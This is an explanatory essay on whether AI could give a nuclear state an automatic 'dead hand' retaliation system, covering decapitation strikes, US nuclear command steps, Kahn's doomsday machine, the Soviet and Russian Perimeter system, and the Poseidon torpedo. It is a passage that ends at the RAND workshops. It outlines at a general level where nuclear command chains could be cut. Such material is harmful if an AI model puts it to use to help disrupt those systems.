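# Whether AI could give a nuclear state a doomsday weapon that survives the killing of its leaders

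## Decapitation, assured retaliation and the idea of a doomsday machine

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and the threat works only if the enemy believes the state would carry it out. Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilians to write on atomic strategy, argued in 1946 that a country's first step must be to guarantee that it can hit back in kind, because the chief purpose of its armed forces was now to avert wars rather than win them. Austin Long quotes the passage in RAND's *Deterrence: From Cold War to Long War* (2008).

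Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that began as the US Air Force's think tank, worked out what such a guarantee requires. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which summarizes his 1958 paper of the same name, a state can rest its deterrent only on the weapons it would have left after a first strike. A state has assured retaliation if it can strike back with devastating force whatever the attacker does first. Some writers use the term more broadly. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) applies it to the American doctrine of responding in proportion to any provocation, small or large. The narrower sense, which concerns an all-out attack, is the relevant one for doomsday machines.

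To retaliate, a state needs more than surviving weapons. Somebody must be alive to order their use and able to get the order through. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. It tempts an attacker because of how nuclear states control their own weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American command system, describes two principles behind that system. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and they must never work without that order. The second principle keeps a rogue officer from starting a war, but it also means that an attacker who kills one person at the right moment might prevent the use of an arsenal he could never have destroyed.

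Geist and Lohn write that Soviet leaders late in the Cold War believed the United States wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and feared that they themselves would be among the targets. The Soviets responded with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after their leaders had died.

Strategists judge such answers by two kinds of stability. First-strike stability exists when no state would gain from a surprise attack, because the attacker would have good reason to fear devastating retaliation. Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation is under pressure to strike first or to escalate. An arrangement that strengthens the first can wreck the second. Geist and Lohn describe overwhelming, automatic retaliation as the ideal deterrent to a surprise attack, but they call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when both governments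 moved nuclear forces as signals and neither was willing to look weak.

### From warning to launch order

How easily could an attacker stop a leader from communicating with the nuclear forces? The best-documented system is the American one, known as nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. Hays describes what would happen to it in an imagined Russian first strike.

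The first constraint is time, because a leader who wants to respond before the warheads land has to complete every step below between warning and impact. When bombers carried the weapons, a defender had hours. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) recounts that missiles reduced this to minutes and that the United States relied more and more on computers to cope. An intercontinental missile may now leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and a hypersonic weapon or a missile launched from a submarine may leave only a few.

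Detection comes first. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket plumes, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere search for the missiles in flight. American practice requires warning from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. An enemy can disrupt detection with anti-satellite weapons, jamming or cyber intrusion. General John Hyten, a former commander of US nuclear forces, called the current warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States has also shut down its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from the south.

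Officers then present the data in a series of conference calls. The calls connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The participants first assess the warning, then confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response, and finally oversee the sending of orders. An attacker who breaks these connections can prevent the participants from conferring without killing any of them.

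The decision belongs to the President alone. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications, and the President proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", before choosing one of the plans. He can do this from the bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from a flying command post. If he dies before choosing, someone has to establish that he is dead, find a successor and connect that person to the forces while the missiles are still incoming.

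Next, the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into Emergency Action Messages, short encrypted orders that go out by several routes at once. They travel by radio, by satellite and from aircraft that trail long antennas to send very-low-frequency signals to submerged submarines. Physical attack, jamming and electromagnetic pulse all threaten this stage, and nuclear explosions can black out radio by disturbing the atmosphere.

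In the last step, the crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must confirm the order and carry it out together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that keep a warhead from arming without the right code. The details are secret, but Hays reports a belief that the codes are closely held at the top and sent down with the order. If that is right, a crew that has lost contact with its superiors may have an intact weapon that it cannot use.

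The United States has built backups against all of this, including airborne command posts, hardened ground stations and rehearsed procedures for communicating over damaged links. An attacker could hardly be certain of cutting every link. But a government that fears decapitation still has to consider whether an enemy in a desperate crisis might think the odds good enough to attack anyway. States with fewer backups than the United States have more reason to worry about this.

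### Who decides, and when

A state can answer the threat in several ways, which differ in who makes the decision to launch and at what moment.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | Does it work if the leaders die first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding out the attack | The leader | After the attack has landed | No |
| Launch under attack | The leader | While missiles are in flight | No, the order has to go out before they die |
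| Predelegation | Subordinates, with authority they received in advance | Once the leaders are dead or out of reach | Yes |
| Machine transfer of authority | Surviving officers, to whom a machine has passed the authority | After set conditions are met | Yes |
| Automatic launch | Nobody at that moment | As soon as set conditions are met | Yes |

Riding out an attack before retaliating gives a leader the most information. By then the leader knows that the attack is real and has some idea of who launched it and which weapons are left to respond with. But the state can retaliate only if both the weapons and someone with authority over them survive.

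Launch under attack removes part of that risk by having the leader decide earlier. Hays reserves the term for a launch after the first detonations, and calls a launch on confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning". Geist and Lohn use it for any launch during an attack, as opposed to riding the attack out, and this section follows their broader usage because it is more convenient. The leader then has only minutes to decide, and may have only sensor data to go on. Geist and Lohn think Russia is moving toward this posture. Its new Sarmat missile sits in a silo that would be unlikely to survive a first strike undefended, so Moscow would need either to defend the silo or to fire early. They warn that planning to fire early could push Russian leaders to launch first in a crisis. US plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the attack.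 Washington deliberately does not disclose which it would choose, on the theory that uncertainty makes an enemy more cautious.

Neither arrangement helps if the leader is dead before the warning reaches him. Predelegation does, because it gives subordinates authority in advance to launch if their superiors are killed or cannot be reached. The British prime minister's sealed letters to submarine captains, which contain instructions in case all contact is lost, are similar. But predelegation allows more people to start a nuclear war, and they may have to judge from a bunker or a submarine whether they lost contact because the capital was destroyed or because a radio failed.

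A machine can make part of that judgement instead. In the fourth arrangement, sensors and computers check for signs of an attack and for contact with the leadership. If they detect an attack but no contact, authority passes to officers in a protected place, who still decide whether to launch. By most accounts, Perimeter works this way. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union seems to have considered and rejected a version that would have fired surviving missiles with no officer involved.

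That rejected version is automatic launch, the fifth arrangement. It counts as a doomsday machine here if the retaliation is massive and nobody can call it off once the system has triggered. Commanders can recall a bomber, but Hays notes that they cannot disable an intercontinental missile after it has left the silo, so any system that fires such missiles by itself meets the second condition within moments. The nickname "dead hand" fits predelegation, machine transfer and automatic launch equally well, since all three let retaliation go ahead after the leaders have died, but many people use it only for the fully automatic system, which causes some confusion.

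Machine transfer and automatic launch need the same sensors, and both depend on a machine's conclusion that an attack has taken place and that the leaders are gone. If that conclusion is wrong, machine transfer gives a few officers an authority they should not have, but they look at the evidence available to them and can refuse to use it. An automatic system would instead launch a nuclear attack in response to one that never happened.

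### Kahn's thought experiment

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn examined the extreme case, a doomsday machine, in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine published an abridged version of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

Kahn imagined that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders would put it out of an enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer with reliable links to hundreds of sensors all over the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would trigger the device, even if everyone in Washington were dead. A Soviet leader would therefore know that ordering such an attack meant killing his own population.

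Kahn rated the doomsday machine against three types of deterrence, which he set out in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960). Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses strategic threats to deter other kinds of extreme provocation. Type III uses limited countermeasures to deter lesser aggression by making it unprofitable. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought the machine looked close to ideal for Type I.

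He then tried to extend it to the other two types with a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its computer would receive enough information to follow world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act. The machine would destroy the world in response to any violation. The scheme fails once the other side copies it. Both countries would race to publish first, and each code would probably begin by forbidding the other country to own such a machine.

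*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings, lists six properties he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three, and it is cheap because Kahn assumed a low price. His verdict on accidents is less clear. He called coding errors an important technical consideration, but he also credited the machine with minimising the probability of accidents or miscalculations, according to Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, a page on a quotation website that gives a fuller version of a sentence the magazine shortened. Perhaps he meant that enemies who knew of the machine would take extraordinary care.

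The machine fails outright on control because no human being could intervene. Kahn argued that one must consider what happens if deterrence breaks down, however unlikely that is, and here a breakdown "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought removing the computer would not solve the problem, because a machine under reliable human control would still give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He doubted that any Western government would pay billions for that, and thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodation to the point of surrender.

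Kahn's objection therefore has two parts, the automatic trigger and the scale of the killing. Only the first applies fully to a system that a state might actually build, which would fire an existing arsenal at the attacker and would not be designed to end all human life. Kahn called a similar system the Homicide Pact Machine. Under it, a failure of Type I deterrence would automatically lead each side to destroy the other. He thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its chief advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own country's equipment, a distinction he expected to matter more to policy-makers than to intellectuals. Kahn thought this way of thinking was so dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

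Kahn's prediction that nobody would build the doomsday machine itself is limited in a similar way. Apart from moral and political revulsion, his main reason was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers with a great deal to lose. He did not extend the argument to every state. Wohlstetter quotes him on the prospect of a state rich and skilled enough for advanced weapons "and yet desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Kahn also reported that most people preferred a force vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accident to an invulnerable force with a one per cent risk of accidental war, but it is harder to say how a government under real threat would choose.

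Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* brought the idea to a mass audience. In the film, a single American bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that Moscow has not yet announced. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, writes that Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn.

### What AI changes

Kahn's computer only counted explosions and compared the total with a number its programmers had chosen, which required no intelligence. Real systems of the period were more capable. SAGE, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s, correlated radar tracks and directed interceptors towards bombers, and McDonnell and colleagues count it as an early case of AI by the standards of its decade. Early-warning radars automatically filtered cluttered returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites could detect the infrared signature of a missile plume. Automation in nuclear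 warning is therefore decades old, but people have kept shifting the term "AI" to whatever computers have most recently become able to do.

The methods did change, however. From the 1950s to the 1980s, Geist and Lohn explain, most AI research tried to reproduce high-level human reasoning with symbols. Expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, are one example. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, later became the leading approach. They adjust to large numbers of examples until their outputs are right, and nobody writes down the rule they follow. The older methods are still widely used, often in combination with the newer ones.

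A retaliation system can act on preset thresholds or weigh evidence. Under a fixed rule of the kind Kahn imagined, the system might launch if sensors register at least five nuclear explosions on home territory and the leadership has been silent for an hour. Anyone who reads that rule can see what would trigger a launch and where the rule would fail. The system would not respond to four explosions that killed the entire government, or to a decapitation strike with conventional missiles, but it would launch after five false readings during a communications failure.

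A learned system could take in far more evidence, including the shape of a seismic signal, the order in which radars went dead, radiation readings, intercepted radio traffic, and the pattern of traffic on military networks before it stopped. In principle, it could combine these into something like a probability that an attack has happened and the leaders are dead, without any single item having to be decisive. It might also recognise an attack that no rule-writer had foreseen. Such a system would bring Kahn's second machine, which had to follow world affairs, closer to something an engineer could attempt.

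Somebody must still decide how high the probability has to be before the weapons are launched. Kahn's programmers set a limit on the number of explosions, which an outsider could in theory check. The builders of a learned system would instead set a limit on the system's own estimate, and they could not list in advance every combination of signals that would push the estimate over that limit. This makes the system harder to test. It also weakens a feature that Kahn's logic relied on, which was that his Soviet leader could be told exactly what would set the machine off.

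## What the Soviet Union and Russia built: Perimeter and Poseidon

Perimeter is the only documented case of a state building a machine to keep retaliation possible after its leaders' deaths. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and officials who talked to Western researchers after the Cold War, and whose accounts did not always agree. More recently, journalists have found purchasing records for a command bunker in the Urals that Russia has spent years enlarging.

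Soviet leaders dreaded having to make a nuclear decision even before the arrival of the missiles usually cited as the reason for Perimeter. In 1972 they took part in an exercise in which an imaginary American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button, and wanted his defence minister to confirm that this was only an exercise. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes this account.

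Work on Perimeter began two years later, in 1974, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on David Hoffman's history of the arms race, *The Dead Hand* (2009). The planners had another reason to worry under Brezhnev's successors. Konstantin Chernenko led the country from 1984 to 1985 and spent most of that time bedridden in hospital. If an attack had come, the man with the authority to respond might have been too ill to use it, or dead with no successor in place.

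The Pershing II, an accurate American missile, reached bases in West Germany in December 1983. Beudot gives six minutes for its flight to Moscow, while according to a Wired passage in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Soviet planners assumed 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Either figure would leave hardly any time to wake a leader and explain the situation. But the Pershings arrived almost a decade after work on Perimeter had started, so they can explain why Moscow wanted to finish the system but not why it started building it.

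Accounts also differ on how Soviet forces planned to respond to a nuclear attack before Perimeter. Beudot describes a policy of launching on warning. Podvig (2026), who runs a long-standing research project on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that from the early 1970s their main plan was to ride out an attack and then retaliate. His version fits the 1974 start better, because a state that plans to retaliate after being hit has to work out who will give the order and how it will reach the missiles.

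The existing command network, Signal, was not much help with that. By the mid-1970s a modernised version let headquarters choose among prepared attack plans and launch by remote control, but it worked only if headquarters survived. The crews were also a problem, because in exercises, Beudot notes, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters back to check that it was genuine.

### How Perimeter works

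The standard description of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped build it. He described a five-step sequence to Thompson (2009), whose Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, brought the system to wide attention.

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. A network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looks for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
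3. If the sensors seem to have found one, the system checks its communication links to the war room of the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. If the links work, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour goes by without more signs of attack, the system treats this as evidence that officials are alive to order a counterattack, and it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes straight to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, over the heads of everyone who would normally have to approve.
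5. Those officers can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly across the country.

Accounts differ on smaller points. Beudot, following Hoffman, describes three duty officers in a spherical bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button.

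Podvig describes the first step differently. In his account, the leadership issues a "preliminary command", normally only after the early-warning system has detected incoming missiles. This command makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order later, but does not launch anything itself. The command centres then wait for the central command post to send the launch order. If they lose contact with the leadership and also have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear detonations on the country's territory, they can issue the order themselves.

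On Yarynich's description, the system might be on for the whole of a tense fortnight, while on Podvig's it would normally be on for only a few minutes before the warheads land. A shorter period gives faulty sensors and broken links less time to do harm. But Perimeter might not protect the state against an attack that killed its leaders without warning, because if they died before issuing the preliminary command, the reserve command posts would lack the authority they needed.

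Podvig also uses the name Perimeter more narrowly than most people, for the command rockets alone, which are one of several means of delivering an order. He treats "Dead Hand" as a loose name for the whole Soviet approach to command. The rockets originally sent orders to missile silos, and later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Missiles in surviving silos would launch on the signal without their crews going through any procedure. This removes the officers who used to ring headquarters, so a few officers in one bunker could fire missiles all over the country. Much of the system is therefore automatic, even if people make the final decision.

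Flight tests of the command rocket started in 1979. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes the test of the full chain on 13 November 1984. A rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an R-36M, the largest Soviet intercontinental missile, left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites observed both launches, but analysts saw nothing remarkable in them until after the Cold War. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

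### The American rockets that carried orders

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System entered service in 1963 with small rockets in Nebraska. From 1967 the Air Force used Minuteman II missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with a radio transmitter in place of the warhead. Officers would record an Emergency Action Message in the transmitter and launch the missile, which would repeat the message from high above the Earth to forces that had lost their other communications links. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

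The American system had no sensors for nuclear explosions, did not check whether the President was alive, and could not transfer authority to anyone. Its rockets could only send an order that someone with authority had given. American missile crews who heard the broadcast would still have had to authenticate it and turn their keys, whereas the Soviet rockets could trigger a launch directly. Perimeter in Podvig's narrow sense is therefore close to the American system, apart from that last step. The Soviet arrangement is a dead hand because the procedure behind the rockets allows an order to go out after everyone who would normally give it is dead.

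### Whether a human had to decide

In the best-known account, Hoffman's history, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system, which he calls Dead Hand, but rejected it in favour of Perimeter. He called Perimeter's bunker officers a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009). His book draws on unpublished documents and on interviews with officials, scientists and soldiers. Much of the account of how Perimeter worked depends on Yarynich, who knew the system directly but had also helped to build it and thought it was a good thing.

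Other testimony suggests something more automatic. The second volume of *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) consists of interviews with former Soviet officials that the American defence contractor BDM conducted for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. Four of the officials who discussed the subject each gave a different account.

| Official | Former post | Account |
|---|---|---|
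| Varfolomei Korobushin (1992) | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | The system existed. Once activated in a crisis, it would launch all missiles automatically on signs of light, radioactivity and overpressure |
| Andrian Danilevich (1992) | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Planners considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous, and better warning and readier missiles made it unnecessary |
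| Vitaly Katayev (1993) | Senior arms adviser, Communist Party Central Committee | The system was operational by the early 1980s. It was not completely automatic, and leaders had to activate it by hand in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov (1993) | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

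Korobushin is the main witness for full automation, but Surikov said Korobushin was the one who advised against it. Either one of them was mistaken or they were talking about different designs. Katayev's date is earlier than the full test of 1984, so he may have misremembered or been thinking of an early component. Smith wrote about these interviews soon after their release and thought they raised the possibility that Perimeter had needed no human approval. He also reported that some of the officials doubted its reliability, and that some questioned whether the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it. The officials were all speaking from memory, years later, about a secret programme that few people would have known in full.

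Better evidence comes from an internal paper of the Communist Party Central Committee from 1985, which Podvig analysed. Its writer complained that a proposal for an automatic mode was getting too little attention, which would have been unnecessary if the mode had already been running. Even the proposal would have switched the mode on only in what Soviet planners called a "threatening period". The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) draws on Podvig's work to describe another design, in which the command rockets would have launched by themselves after somebody activated Perimeter, unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners dropped this design because they might have been unable to stop the process.

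The evidence therefore favours Hoffman for the 1980s. However, Podvig now writes that the command system could technically have run automatically in that decade too, although the Soviet Union did not use it that way. In 2006 he had written that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The two statements are compatible if the 2006 statement is about the rockets and the newer one is about the command posts that would order their launch. Even so, the Soviet Union had the parts for an automatic launch, and only its leaders' decision not to connect them kept the system from being automatic.

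Accounts differ on how much protection the officers provided. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button if the conditions on its short checklist were met. Yarynich called the crew a last layer of sanity and doubted that all of them would do it, since there might seem little point once half the globe was gone. Podvig doubts that having a human rather than a machine matters much at this stage, because a wire could replace an operator deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on.

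An incident in Yarynich's book gives some support to the optimists. The Rocket Forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error. In 1983 a Soviet officer also did not treat a satellite warning of American missiles as real. But the chain of command was working in both cases, and in the first the divisions could ask headquarters about the order. The men in the Perimeter bunker could not do this, because they would receive their authority only when there was nobody left to ask.

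### A deterrent that nobody knew about

The Soviet Union told its enemies nothing about Perimeter. The first detailed public account came in 1993, two years after the Soviet collapse, from Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command. When Thompson was researching his article in 2009, neither George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, nor the former CIA director James Woolsey had heard of the system. Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Keeping such a system secret is the mistake at the centre of *Dr. Strangelove*. It cannot deter attackers from killing the leaders if they do not know that retaliation would follow anyway.

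Hoffman and others told ABC News that the Soviets feared the United States would try to disable Perimeter if it found out about it. This is plausible, because the system relied on a few bunkers, rockets and radio links. The Soviet state also kept nearly everything about its nuclear forces secret, and it may never have considered the advantages of announcing Perimeter. According to Thompson's sources, the builders meant the system to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, in which case the Americans did not need to know about it.

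From his reading of the 1985 proposal, Podvig presumes that the leadership would have issued the preliminary command at the start of a crisis and informed the adversary. The details could then have stayed secret in peacetime, and the threat would have become public when it was needed. This would have been risky, because American leaders first hearing of such a machine during a confrontation might have taken it for a bluff or a sign that Moscow was preparing to attack.

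The Soviet Union still had a deterrent while Perimeter was secret, because Washington knew about its thousands of warheads and could never be sure that a decapitation strike would prevent them all from being launched. Perimeter would have made retaliation more likely if war came, but it can have done little to deter an American president before it became public in 1993.

### Is Perimeter still in service?

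Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter is on combat duty, though they have given few details. The clearest statement, also one of the oldest, came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, quotes him as saying that if an order for a retaliatory strike cannot reach some of the launchers, Perimeter's rockets can transmit it to them. This matches Podvig's account of Perimeter as a communications system, and Karakayev did not claim that a machine could produce the order.

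President Vladimir Putin told his military commanders in November 2020 that much depended on whether nuclear command systems could survive and keep working in combat. He also mentioned the creation of an absolutely protected command post for the strategic nuclear forces. The remark appears in a Ukrainian report, Інше ТВ's *Що таке "Мертва рука" Путіна. Для чого РФ відновила ядерний проєкт «Периметр»* (2026). Object 1335 is a bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals. Putin was probably referring to it, because a chronology of the military unit there, which Podvig has published in translation, uses almost the same phrase for its purpose.

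Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought the nickname back into the news in the summer of 2025. During a quarrel with Donald Trump, he wrote on Telegram about how dangerous the legendary "Dead Hand" could be. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"* reports that Trump announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate" areas. Medvedev was making a threat, and he did not say how the system works or whether it had changed.

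The claims of September 2026 come from a joint investigation of Object 1335 by The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile. Danwatch wrote that Russia had reactivated Perimeter there, but Podvig points out that the Dossier Center's story avoids that framing. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) relies on more than two million procurement documents, on blueprints, and on interviews with former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general. The purchases began in earnest in 2018 and included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. The Kremlin did not answer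 the reporters' questions, according to Dima (2026), in *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali*.

These records are strong evidence of a large building project, but they don't settle whether Perimeter had ever been off. Podvig is firm that it had not. The unit's chronology puts the start of construction in 1982, and he reads it as leaving no doubt that the facility has been operating for some time. The dates Russian officers have published don't show that the system was reactivated. Victor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to place the Perimeter automation system there on experimental combat duty, and in 2025 a colonel named Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. New equipment can enter service without the old equipment having stopped, and Karakayev had already described Perimeter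 as on duty in 2011, so "upgraded" is a better description than "reactivated".

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, covered the story in Есина (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, but the article only summarizes the foreign journalists' findings and is not official confirmation. The experts also disagree about Moscow's motives. The article quotes the American arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian lecturer in intelligence links the protection of the site to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those strikes could explain recent work but not most of the project, because purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, years earlier. Podvig does not consider the project paranoid, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

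Some analysts suspect that Moscow left the tenders in public view so that Western governments would notice, as iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* also reports. That would reverse the Soviet mistake of keeping Perimeter secret. But Danwatch says that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, and that its reporters needed complex scripts and servers in three countries to copy the files. A bureaucracy buying cement and light fittings through its usual channels could also have left the tenders public by accident.

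### Automatic, but not necessarily AI

Khalin also makes the most important claim about the human role, that after the upgrade the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In 2026 he referred to a "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". In Russian usage, an automated system does part of the work and an operator confirms the result, while an automatic one needs no further command once somebody has activated it. ТСН's *"Мертвая рука" Путина*, a Ukrainian report on the Dossier Center's findings, traces the new component to a secret decree of 2005 and says that it had passed its tests by 2010.

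Khalin led that work, so he is in a position to know. But he is retired and has reason to be proud of what he built, and the Russian government has not confirmed what he wrote. Even he says only that the system can run in automatic mode, not that it routinely does. According to ТСН, the investigation includes no claim that Russia keeps the system permanently ready to start a nuclear war by itself. The country's leaders would first have to activate it in a period of direct military threat. After that, their deaths might no longer stop the launch. An automatic mode used in this way, with a massive strike and no possibility of recall, would meet the definition of a doomsday machine. No public document establishes whether Russian leaders would ever select it.

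None of the Russian statements described above mentions AI or describes anything that requires it, although popular accounts sometimes call Perimeter an AI system. A computer can check, without any ability to learn, whether it has received a preliminary command, whether sensors have registered nuclear explosions and whether a communication line has gone dead. These are fixed conditions of the kind Kahn imagined in 1960, and Soviet engineers could build a system to check them with the technology of the 1980s. Russia may have added newer methods in the upgrade, for instance to interpret sensor data, but purchases of steel and cable are not evidence of that. Khalin's term "automatic" describes who gives the final command, so it would apply equally to a very simple circuit.

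Podvig thinks that concern about automation should focus on the warning stage rather than on the reserve command post. By the time the command post has a decision to make, somebody has already judged that an attack is coming and issued the preliminary command. In Russia, machines already help assess the warning data on which that judgement rests. A mistake in that assessment would make every later step possible, and officers who simply accept what their screens show would not prevent it.

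### Poseidon

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is the other Russian system that might be called a doomsday weapon. The outside world first learned of it in November 2015, when Russian television showed a general looking at a page about an "Oceanic Multipurpose System Status-6". The Kremlin said the broadcast was an accident. According to the page, the weapon would attack important economic sites on an enemy's coast and create wide zones of radioactive contamination that would be unusable for a long time. Putin officially announced the project in March 2018, and a public vote chose the name Poseidon.

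The torpedo is roughly 20 metres long, and a small reactor gives it a range that Russian sources put at 10,000 kilometres or more. Reported yields run from about two megatons to a hundred, and the higher figures are doubtful. A submarine releases it at sea. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so its operators could not steer it from Russia as they might an aerial drone. It has to navigate, avoid obstacles and perhaps evade pursuers on its own. Even at 200 kilometres an hour, near the top of the reported speeds, a journey of 7,000 kilometres would take about a day and a half.

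That speed makes Poseidon a poor weapon for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles, because the enemy would have plenty of time to launch them. It makes more sense as a weapon of revenge, since American missile defences cannot intercept it. Putin presented it in 2018 among several new weapons meant to defeat those defences. Poseidon is therefore meant for a case where Russia's leaders order a strike and the missiles fail to get through, unlike Perimeter, which is meant for a case where the leaders are killed but the weapons survive.

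Poseidon is designed to deliver a warhead autonomously after people have decided to use it. Russia has described no arrangement in which the torpedo itself would detect that a war had begun. A submarine crew would still need an order to release it, and a decapitation strike could prevent that order from arriving, as it could for any other submarine weapon. Poseidon threatens contamination on a huge scale, as Kahn's doomsday machine does, but Kahn's machine would launch automatically. Poseidon would do the same only if Russia sent torpedoes out in advance with instructions to attack if they detected a nuclear war or stopped receiving a signal from home. That would be automatic launch under water, with the same problem of interpreting silence that computers in a bunker would have, but with far worse communications.

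The Russian navy received the *Belgorod*, a converted submarine designed to carry the Poseidon torpedo, in July 2022. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo had run on its own reactor for the first time. His announcement is the main public evidence for the test, and Russia had not then declared the torpedo operational. A few days later the shipyard at Severodvinsk launched a second submarine designed to carry Poseidons, the *Khabarovsk*.

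## The view that no nuclear state will build one by 2040

The Soviet Union considered automatic launch and, on the best evidence, left the last step to officers. Some specialists expect every nuclear state to keep making that choice until at least 2040. They expect AI to do harm in less dramatic ways, by changing what leaders know, what they fear and how long they have to think. They see the doomsday machine as a distraction from those dangers.

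The 2040 date comes from a 2018 RAND paper by Geist, a historian who works on nuclear security, and Lohn, an engineer. The paper is also the main support for the claim that experts agree no state will build such a machine, but Geist and Lohn wrote nothing that strong.

### What the RAND experts agreed on

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first, in Santa Monica. The organisers assumed that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they started from political scenarios: a Russia with a significant lead over the United States in strategic weapons, a China that had caught up with both, a Pakistan that had used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw, and a collapsing North Korean regime that lashed out at its neighbours. The participants worked out what forces each country would have and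 looked for uses of AI that might appeal to that country.

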